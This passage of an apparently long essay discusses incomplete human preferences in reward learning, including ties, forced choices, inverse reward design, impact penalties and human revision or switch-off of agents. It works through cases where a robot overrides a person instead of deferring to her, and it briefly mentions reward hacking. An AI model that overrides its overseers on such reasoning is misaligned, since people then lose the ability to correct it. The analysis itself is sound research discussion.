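| Better, worse or equal | Equal | Equal, or an arbitrary winner |
| The same, plus "cannot compare" (Christiano and colleagues) | Even split | Nothing |
| One option or both (Benavoli and colleagues) | Both | Both |
| Better, worse, indifferent or in conflict (Flanigan and Si) | Indifferent | In conflict |

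In 1967 and again in 1970, statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. Flanigan and Si report that Liu and colleagues applied these extensions to language models in 2024 and found that ignoring ties makes learning worse. The extended models make a tie most likely when two scores are equal and less likely as the scores move apart, so they resemble the threshold model of people who cannot notice small differences. A tie-aware reward model learns ties better, but like the threshold model it gives each option only one score, so it cannot represent the gaps in the unsettled person's preferences.

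### When a forced choice looks like a mistake

Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing people to choose where their preferences have gaps also makes them look less competent than they are. They start from a game that Hadfield-Menell and others devised, in which a robot learns a person's utility from her choices. The robot can then carry out a new action, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may accept the action or stop it.

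Whether a robot should defer to a person depends on how reliably she chooses and how much the robot knows about what she wants. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring is never optimal if the robot is certain what she wants and she sometimes chooses wrongly, because deferring can then only introduce her mistakes. If she always chooses correctly and the robot is uncertain what she wants, deferring is always optimal.

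Now suppose she is fully rational but has two utility functions that sometimes disagree. When she has to choose, she averages them, using slightly different weights each time. In the running example, the two functions are x − z and x + z, so averaging them amounts to drawing a new w for each choice. Suppose w varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. She always picks A+ over A, because w doesn't affect that comparison. She picks B over A half the time, and A+ over B about 55% of the time. This will look odd to anyone who assumes she has a single utility function with w = 0, because she never misses a difference of a tenth of a unit between A+ and A but is close to guessing when the same difference separates A+ from B.

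In general, let D be the difference between two options under her usual average, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences under her two utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues show that she picks the first option with a probability of approximately

Φ(D / (τ|D₁ − D₂|)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ measures how much the averaging weights vary. This has the same form as a standard model of random error, except that the apparent error grows as her utility functions disagree more.

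A robot that is certain her weight on z is zero would override her. Between (6, 10) and (5, 0), she would pick (6, 10) about 69% of the time. The robot values these options at 6 and 5, so it expects an average of 5.69 if it defers to her and 6 if it picks (6, 10) itself. It therefore acts without asking. The other 31% of her choices look like errors to the robot, but she made them because she has no settled view of z.

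Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report incomparability and learning several utility functions. They prove that a robot's choice to defer to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is better by her standards. This is weaker than the earlier result that deferring is always optimal, and the robot may remain undecided. The proof also assumes the status-quo rule, under which she keeps the present option unless the new one is better. In a small demonstration, the method learned two hidden utility functions from 100 choices, up to changes of scale that don't affect the choices, but the researchers had fixed the number of functions in advance.

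They conclude that current alignment procedures are flawed from the start, because the data usually come from forced choices. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, since a robot that tracks its uncertainty may still defer to someone who seems error-prone. In 1,000 simulations with noisy preferences and a single utility function, robots that modelled their uncertainty sometimes deferred, while those that kept only a best estimate never did. The result also depends on people choosing unpredictably across a gap. If someone always made the same choice across a gap, she would look perfectly consistent, and the robot would mistake her habit for a preference.

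### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si simulate several such habits. In their model, a person has several priorities, such as saving as many lives as possible or protecting her family. Each priority has a weight and a complete ranking of the options. For each pair of options, the model adds up the weighted evidence for one, s⁺, and for the other, s⁻. She is indifferent if s⁺ + s⁻ is below a threshold, as when a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. She is in conflict if the total reaches the threshold but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is less than a set fraction of the total, as when she must choose between her mother and a thousand strangers. Otherwise she has a preference.

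The Bradley–Terry model is provably a special case of this model, with both thresholds set to zero and with priorities that allow each comparison to be judged separately from the rest. Indecision then has zero probability, and any variation in a person's answers counts as noise around a single difference in score.

In the simulations, a decision rule selects one of five candidates, each with five features, to receive a benefit. A person answers a learner's questions about which of two candidates the rule should select. The learner assumes that all her answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, but they do so only when she has a preference. Otherwise, she follows one of three habits. The table gives the resulting losses as percentages of the utility at stake, averaged over 40 random sets of true weights.

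| What she does when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows her most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like herself | 2.6% | 39% |

The error in the learned weights was between 14% and 24% of the largest possible error. Coin tosses did not bias the weights in any particular direction, but the other habits did. When the simulated person followed the most important priority that could settle the choice, the learner overestimated the weight of her top feature in 38 of the 40 runs.

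Letting people say they are undecided can prevent these distortions, and it also makes learning faster. Flanigan and Si set both thresholds at 0.4 and compared learners' errors after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2. The error was 0.014 for a learner that used separate answers for indifference and conflict, 0.16 for one whose subject answered every question exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and 0.34 for one that discarded undecided answers. An undecided answer narrows down the weights because it shows that the evidence is weak or that the two sides nearly balance. Discarding those answers removes a biased part of the data, so the learner may never reach the right weights, which is a strong argument against leaving out incomparable pairs.

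In simulations, a single "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for indifference and conflict. But the simulations measured only how quickly the learner found the weights, so they do not show that the distinction is unimportant. Flanigan and Si point out that a decision rule can be flexible where people are indifferent, and that conflict is a sign of a morally difficult choice.

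Two assumptions limit what the model can show about unsettled preferences. First, the simulated person always has an exact weight for each feature, and the learner knows what the features are. In the running example, however, w has no single true value from which to measure an error. Second, the model treats an absence of considerations as indifference. If the resident has no priority concerning ultraviolet light, two lamps that differ only in ultraviolet light produce no evidence on either side, so the model classifies her as indifferent.

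An even split in answers sometimes means only that the question was too narrow. Flanigan and Si describe a person who has to allocate two identical goods between two recipients and cares mainly that each gets one. If someone asks her about each good separately, her concern for equality favours neither recipient, because who should get one good depends on who gets the other. If one recipient is a relative and she also cares slightly about her family, she will choose the relative both times. A standard learner then infers that she cares only about her family and gives the relative both goods. With weights of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family, this allocation scores 0.1, while giving each recipient one good scores 0.95. More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

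### Looking for the gap afterwards

Wang argues that common optimization methods prevent a developer from finding the gaps by examining the trained system, and calls this difficulty the Identification Problem. A weighted sum gives every option a number, so any two options are either ranked or tied.

A Pareto front also does not separate gaps from ties. It lists the options that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. A bundle of three apples and four oranges can be on the front with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges, whether the person values them equally or cannot rank them. The front can even include pairs that she ranks easily, such as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

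Entropy measures how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the options. It is high when the system is unsure, when two options are equally good, and when they are incommensurable. It may even be misleading in the Bradley–Terry example, because the fitted model puts the choice between A+ and B at 66%, compared with 50% for two equal options.

Wang's point about Pareto fronts depends on what the objectives are. If they are apples and oranges, the front doesn't reflect any exchange rates the person has settled. Comparing options on each of her admissible utilities instead, such as x − z and x + z, does separate gaps from ties. But records of forced choices usually contain too little information to learn those utilities.

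Wang doubts that an extra answer option would solve the problem. Respondents would have to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and from uncertainty, which takes careful conceptual work. A small group of experts might manage it, but they would not represent the population. People do seem able to report indecision of some kind. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 participants each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20, although they counted hedging and self-correction as signs. In another study they cite, participants choosing between kidney patients often used an explicit option to say they were undecided.

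The small-improvement test can help to separate a tie from a gap even if respondents have never heard of incommensurability, so they may not need to label the difference themselves. Wang holds that choices alone cannot clearly reveal the distinction. The laboratory tests with several selections or paid deferral suggest that this view is too pessimistic for a well-designed set of questions. Wang's view is more plausible for ordinary preference data, which will contain a slightly improved version of an option only by chance.

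### Where a tie is close enough

Some critics think the problem goes beyond answer formats. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences do not adequately represent human values. They say that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a single reward function cannot represent values that have no common scale. They suggest representing incomplete preferences with ranges or vectors of utilities, and aligning AI systems with norms suited to their social roles. They think learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks and for contexts where people are willing to put their values on one scale.

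Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. Wang shares some of these concerns but replies to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that social norms can themselves lead to choices between incommensurable options. He also expects developers to keep using preference data because it is abundant and depends less on experts.

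A defender of ordinary reward models can accept much of this and still say that ties are a good enough approximation for everyday tasks. Someone who cannot rank two wordings of an email will probably be content with either. Wang accepts that picking arbitrarily is appropriate in some low-stakes choices, and that a self-driving car cannot hand every hard choice back to its driver. The average losses in Flanigan and Si's simulations were small, which also supports this view.

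This reply is convincing when the system chooses among options similar to those people compared and little depends on the choice. But the average losses came from candidates drawn at random. An optimizer searches for options with unusually high scores and may find the cases where the learned weights are most wrong. In those simulations, the worst-case losses were about 15 to 42 times the average.

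The reply is weakest when the people making the comparisons do not know about a feature. Suppose they can see x but not z. A and B look identical to them, and A+ looks slightly better than both. They split evenly on A and B, and they pick A+ over either 95% of the time. These are the indifferent person's answers, so the model fits them perfectly with w = 0 and a statistical test detects no misfit. A "cannot compare" button would not help, because nobody would have a reason to press it. To find out whether their preferences have a gap, the developer would have to tell them about z before asking.

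## Acting on features whose value is unsettled

A developer may learn about a feature only after a system is in use, or may ask people about it and find that they have no settled view. The system still has to act in a world where the feature varies. Researchers have proposed several designs, which differ in the evidence they use about the feature and in what the system does when that evidence is insufficient.

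### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the objective its designer wrote as evidence of what she wants rather than a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. She never thinks about lava, and there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her objective literally will later drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

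The method assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the training environment. If Alice's true weights are w\*, the probability that she writes down the weights w̃ is proportional to

exp(β w\* · φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that a robot following w̃ would produce in training, and β measures how good she is at writing objectives. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible w\*. Two sets of true weights that differ only on lava fit her objective equally well, because no training route crossed lava. The robot's beliefs about the value of lava therefore stay as they were before it saw the objective.

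Suppose every training option in the running example had z = 0, and the designer wrote "maximize x". Her objective would leave the probability of each w from −1 to 1 unchanged. If training had instead offered (5, 0) and (6, 10), her objective would have led to (6, 10), and a robot that trusted her would conclude that w is probably above −0.1. That inference is sound only if she could see z and judge its effects. If nobody measured z during training, the robot would wrongly infer that she approved of those effects when she didn't know about them.

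Uncertainty about w does not by itself make the robot careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, and here the average weight is zero. They therefore had the robot sample possible weights and choose the route whose worst score across the sample was highest, a form of maximin.

They compared two versions of this planner, one that uses a single worst set of weights for the whole route and one that uses the worst weights at each step. On a route that passes through z = 4 and then z = −4, a single weight makes the two steps cancel out, so the feature seems to make no difference. Taking the worst weight at each step gives a loss of 4 both times. The step-by-step version was much more robust in their tests. They suggest this is because the sample then needs only one bad weight for each kind of terrain, while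 the other version needs a single set of weights that is bad for every kind at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried several reference points, since maximin depends on which level of a feature counts as neutral. If the starting state is neutral, a very uncertain robot stays where it is, much as it would under the status-quo rule. Using the average features of the training routes worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They expect the right choice of reference point to depend on the situation.

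### The Lavaland experiments

The researchers tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava square. In the easier version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In the harder version, it had no indicator for lava, only 50 numerical readings per square whose distribution depended on the terrain.

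In the harder version, the intended reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers turned this into a written objective in two ways. In the first, they fitted a linear formula to the readings from 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. A robot that treated this formula as evidence avoided lava much as it had in the easier version. In the second, they classified each square as dirt, grass or target before scoring it. All the methods did much worse with this approach, because a lava square could easily be mistaken for a target. A system that describes everything in familiar categories may lose the information that something is unfamiliar.

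The method's inventors acknowledge that a risk-averse robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected asking the designer follow-up questions to be the key to solving this problem.

### Later versions

One way to get more evidence is to use more training environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a method in which the designer writes a separate objective for each environment and the system combines them. A feature absent from one environment may appear in another.

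The same year, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added questions for the user. In its example, Alice wants a cheap flight but would pay $5 more to avoid a stopover and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. She corrects her software's objective until it picks the right flight from the training list, but does not notice that the objective ignores whether a flight is overnight. The software later buys an overnight flight because it is cheaper. It could not have learned her view of overnight flights from her original objective, which shows only which flight she considers best on the training list. With the new method, the software asks her to choose between two other objectives, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so the software learns that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

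*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended this to features that appear only after deployment. The system collects the environments it meets into batches, asks questions about each batch, and plans cautiously in the meantime. In one experiment with six batches, each of which introduced new features, the system needed about 40 belief updates to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start.

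This result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar features than it seems. Each candidate objective already contained a weight for every feature, including those that had not yet appeared. The system also made ten updates per batch, so it had made 40 by the end of the fourth batch, before the last features appeared. It may have settled those features' weights by eliminating candidates from a fixed list, which people cannot do with a feature they have never thought of.

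One of Liampas's cautious planners subtracts the variance of the reward from its average. If w is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, the variance of wz is z²/3. On the earlier menu, where x = 5 + 0.1|z|, this planner maximizes

5 + 0.1|z| − z²/3,

and so moves z by only 0.15 in either direction. Liampas found that cautious planners could also show "blindness to success", staying in safe places and ignoring their goal. He warns that a planner with a large enough penalty might even prefer an action that is certain to be harmful to a good one with an uncertain reward.

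More recent work estimates uncertainty in larger problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring a distribution over rewards from an expert's behaviour instead of from a written objective. The method estimates the long-run value of each action and works back to the rewards, which avoids solving a new planning problem for every candidate reward. It can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games. But it fits its uncertainty only where it has data, so Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding data from situations that the expert never visited. Someone has to supply such data for an unfamiliar feature before the system's estimate of its own uncertainty is very informative.

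*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes giving less weight to rewards that both models and people are uncertain about. This would help with a feature that people know about and disagree on, but not if people can see only x, because their answers then show no uncertainty about z.

### Requiring agreement

Wang suggests building a system from several reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. If all the models rank one option higher, the system prefers it. If they all score the options equally, it is indifferent. If they disagree, it classifies the choice as hard. A small improvement to one option usually does not end the disagreement, so the design passes the small-improvement test. The idea comes from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury in which each juror has a permissible ranking.

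The calculation resembles robust optimization, which looks for choices that do well across a range of possible weights. But Wang emphasizes that robust optimization assumes one set of weights is correct but unknown, whereas each model in his design is a permissible way of weighing the objectives and none is uniquely correct. He offers the design as a concept and has not tested it.

Whether the models reproduce an unsettled person's preferences depends on where their weights come from. Two models with weights of −1 and 1 do so in the running example. If the weights run only from −0.05 to 0.05, every model ranks (6, 10) above (5, 0), because ten units of z subtract at most half a unit, which is less than the one unit gained on the other feature. Models trained on comparisons in which z never varied could all end up with a weight near zero, and would then agree about z even though nobody has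 a view on it.

### Changing less

Another approach is to limit how much the system changes the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the simplest case, in which an agent leaves every omitted feature exactly where it was, so any gain in the proxy objective is a real gain. This also works for unsettled features, because the difference in value between (x, z) and (x′, z) is x − x′ whatever weight z is given. But someone has to identify the omitted features, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think that avoiding effects on a large, unknown set of features is hard.

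Impact penalties are based on the total change to the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to penalize an agent according to how far the probable states of the world differ from those expected if the agent had never existed. In the running example, a penalty of one unit for each unit of change in z would reproduce the status-quo rule exactly, since the agent would gain from a move only if x rose by more than z changed.

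The system's behaviour also depends on the baseline from which the penalty measures change. Suppose z would drift from 0 to 4 if the system did nothing. If the baseline is the starting state, the system has a reason to push z back to 0. If the baseline is the world without the system, it has a reason to leave z at 4. The person's preferences don't favour either result, because her view of z is unsettled.

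A quantilizer limits the search instead. As Cross and colleagues describe it, crediting Taylor (2016), it selects an action from the top fraction q of actions rather than always taking the best one. If the system draws actions from ordinary practice and picks at random from the top tenth, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it is in ordinary practice. Suppose one ordinary action in a thousand moves z beyond 9. The quantilizer takes such an action at most 1% of the time, even if nobody has heard of z, while a maximizer might take one every time. But the risk accumulates over repeated decisions. At 1% per decision, the chance of at least one such action in a hundred independent decisions is about 63%. The protection also depends on ordinary practice being safe.

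### Revising the objective

The designer can also keep changing the objective. In a second model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the agent a new proxy objective or switches it off. They show that she can make steady progress if the agent changes the world slowly enough for her to react and sacrifices omitted features only to gain more of the included ones. At each interval, she includes the features that add most to her utility for the resources they use.

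In the content-recommendation example, a feature's sensitivity falls as its amount increases. When there is 1 unit each of revenue and quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, the designers should put revenue and quality in the objective. They should stop when all four features reach 5 units, because the sensitivities are then equal. This is also the best feasible state, but optimizing a fixed objective passes through it without stopping.

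If the agent can also hold features fixed, the person can let it trade only the most sensitive feature against the least sensitive one, and keep updating the pair. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best feasible state.

These results assume that the person knows how much she cares about each feature at the margin. On the running example's menu, moving z by one unit gains a tenth of a unit of x, so z matters more than x at the margin whenever the weight on z is above 0.1 or below −0.1. Someone whose weight on z could be anything from −1 to 1 cannot say whether x or z belongs in the objective. She can still revise the objective later if the harm is visible and comes soon enough.

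### Learning from how things already are

People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so its present state is evidence of what they want. Liampas describes a 2019 method by Shah and co-authors that uses this evidence to infer which changes people would object to. If a garden path bends around a flower bed, a robot can infer that someone wanted the flowers to survive, even if its instructions do not mention them.

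Inferring what people want from how things are requires that they could have arranged things differently and knew what they were choosing. Suppose a community has kept z at 0 for years, although moving it to either 10 or −10 would have gained a unit of x. No single weight on z explains this, because rejecting 10 requires a weight below −0.1 and rejecting −10 requires one above 0.1. People may dislike large changes in either direction, or they may have had no settled view and kept to the status quo, or they may never have heard of z. A street's present level of ultraviolet light is probably a by-product of the lamps that were available, so it is weak evidence of what residents want.

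The designs make very different choices on the same menu.

| Design | What it takes in | Does it need to detect z? | Level of z chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design, averaging over weights | Written objective and training environment | Yes, at least indirectly | 10 or −10 |
| Inverse reward design, worst case relative to the present state | The same | Yes, at least indirectly | 0 |
| Subtracting the variance | Probabilities for the weights | Yes | 0.15 or −0.15 |
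| Unanimous ensemble | Several sets of weights | Yes | No verdict if weights run from −1 to 1 |
| Penalty of λ per unit of change | Present state or another baseline | Yes | 0 if λ is above 0.1, an extreme if below |
| Quantilizer, top tenth | Range of ordinary actions | No | 9 or more in either direction, if all levels are equally common |
| Regular revision | Corrections from a person | No, but the person must notice harm | Towards an extreme until she intervenes |

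### What asking is worth

Suppose w is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. If the planner must choose without knowing w, his best average score is 6, at either extreme. If he learns w first, he can choose 10 when it is positive and −10 when it is negative, for a score of 6 + 10|w|. The average of |w| is one half, so his average score rises to 11. Asking is therefore worth up to five units of the familiar benefit.

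The best level depends only on the sign of w, so it is enough for a resident to tell him that ultraviolet light is bad, even if she can't say how bad. Even if she has only an 80% chance of getting the sign right, and that chance is the same for every size of w, his expected score is still 9.

But the calculation assumes that the resident has a true w for the planner to learn. If her view is unsettled, she may honestly answer "I don't know", and the planner still has to choose. If the form does not allow that answer, asking her may leave him worse off. Suppose he asks her to choose between (5, 0) and (5, 10), and she tosses a coin and picks (5, 10). If he believes that the answer reveals her true weight, he concludes that w lies between 0 and 1 and expects (6, 10) to score 11. But its score under her admissible utilities still ranges from −4 to 16.

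Mindermann and colleagues select questions by how much the answer should reveal, after subtracting the noise they expect in it. They calculate that noise by assuming that the person has a true reward function and chooses nearly optimally by it, so the problem remains. They recognize that people may find it hard to compare two objectives that differ in many ways, and therefore suggest asking people to set the weights of a few features, perhaps with sliders, while the others stay fixed. This is easier for someone who has a view on each feature but is confused by many at once, though someone with no settled view on a feature still has no weight to give it. Both they and Liampas tested their methods on simulated people with known rewards, so neither test included people without settled views.

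Asking people about a feature may also create the preference that the survey was meant to measure. In the earlier survey, asking what residents would pay produced an average weight of 0.4, and asking what compensation they would want produced −0.3. A council that used the first wording would choose (6, 10), worth 10 at that weight. If it used the second, it would choose (6, −10), worth 9 at the other weight. Either choice would appear to make residents much better off than staying at 5, although the two choices are opposites.

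### Who may settle the question

Raskoff argues in *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* that steering a person towards one option can violate her autonomy even when she has no settled preference to override. Deciding how to weigh one's values, or what kind of person to be, is itself an exercise of autonomy, which Raskoff calls formative autonomy.

Raskoff describes two ways a nudge can interfere with formative autonomy. Someone nudged towards a legal career may drift into it without ever deciding that it suits their values better than the alternative. Or they may adapt, coming to prefer being a lawyer only because they have become one. Raskoff thinks adaptation is arguably worse, because something outside the person has settled their preference for them. She adds that violations of formative autonomy are not always wrong all things considered, and leaves open how a person can settle such a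 preference rationally.

Adaptation makes it hard to judge a decision by asking people afterwards. If a council installs lamps with z = 10 and residents report five years later that they like the light, the council may have chosen well, or the residents may have got used to the lamps. The views of residents who had thought about the feature before the council acted would be stronger evidence.

The argument is strongest for choices that shape one person's life, such as a career or a medical treatment. A street lamp affects everyone who lives nearby, so no resident can decide alone, and many may not want to spend time thinking about ultraviolet light. A council can reasonably decide for them after a fair procedure, but it would be wrong to say that the council had discovered what they already wanted.

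Wang distinguishes three ways for an AI system to handle a choice it has classified as hard. It can refer the choice to a person, pick at random, or revise its own objectives to resolve it. Referral is often too slow. Random choice uses few resources and may be fairer, but it seems unsuitable for important decisions. Wang thinks that only revising objectives would resemble what people do when they make up their minds, and that no current technology allows it. He also sees reasons against trying, since a system's objectives may drift away from ours if it can revise them, and people may want to make some choices about values themselves.

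### If every action changes something

The main objection to caution is that almost every action changes some feature that nobody has evaluated. Suppose an action moves a thousand unfamiliar features by 0.01 each, and the weight of each feature could be anywhere from −1 to 1. In the worst case the person loses 10 units, so the status-quo rule forbids the action unless it gains more than 10 units of x. Paving a road or planting a tree might easily fail this test. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove an extreme version of this problem for their interactive model. If the person knows only that the agent will improve its proxy, and guards against the worst way it could do so, her best policy is to switch the agent off immediately.

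The present state may be the result of accident or of earlier decisions that nobody examined, so there is no special reason to think it is good. Leaving it alone can also harm people who would have gained from a change.

Part of the problem comes from assuming that every weight is as bad as possible at once. If the thousand weights were independent and equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, their combined effect would have a standard deviation of only about 0.18 units. An action that gained one unit of x would then almost certainly be an improvement. This reasoning requires probabilities that the person may not have. It also fails if the features have a common cause. If all thousand changes come from the same chemical, they may well all be bad.

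*Thresholds* allow the planner to ignore small changes. If he ignores any movement of z below 0.1, the person can lose at most 0.1 units through z from a single decision. But a hundred such decisions can move z from 0 to nearly 10, so the threshold has to apply to the total change since some fixed date, which requires a record of z. The right threshold also depends on how large the weight could be, and the planner can only guess at that for a feature people have barely heard of.

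A *limit on how far a feature may move* caps the possible loss. If the planner must keep z within R of its starting level of 0, the person can lose at most 0.9R. However small R is, that loss is still nine times the gain of 0.1R in the familiar benefit. A limit therefore makes a bad outcome bearable, but it does not make the move an improvement by her standards, and the status-quo rule would still reject it. A limit is most useful when it gives people time to learn about the feature.

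*Reversibility* can help more, because it allows a trial. Suppose the lamps will be in use for ten years, and the council tries z = 10 for one year, learns w, and then uses whichever extreme is better for the other nine. The total score is 60 + 100w if w is positive and 60 + 80|w| if it is negative, while staying at (5, 0) scores 50. The trial is therefore better at every weight from −1 to 1, so even the status-quo rule permits it. If the council could not switch after the first year, the total would be 60 + 100w, which could be as low as −40.

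The result is less favourable if both extremes might be bad. When the person's utility is x − |z|, the trial scores −4 in the first year and 5 in each later year, for a total of 41 instead of 50. Trying z = 1 first would reduce the loss to 0.9. The council also needs to be able to reverse the consequences, not just the level of z. If the lamps wipe out the local moths in the first year, turning down the ultraviolet light will not bring them back. A year with the new lamps may also change residents' tastes instead of revealing them.

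Trials also help when the present state came about by accident. Suppose z is already at 10, and the council tries z = 9 for a year, which is enough to reveal the weight. Over ten years, the trial loses at most 1.1 units compared with leaving z alone, and it gains about 181 if w is −1. No trial is better than leaving z alone at every weight, because leaving it alone is best if w is 1.
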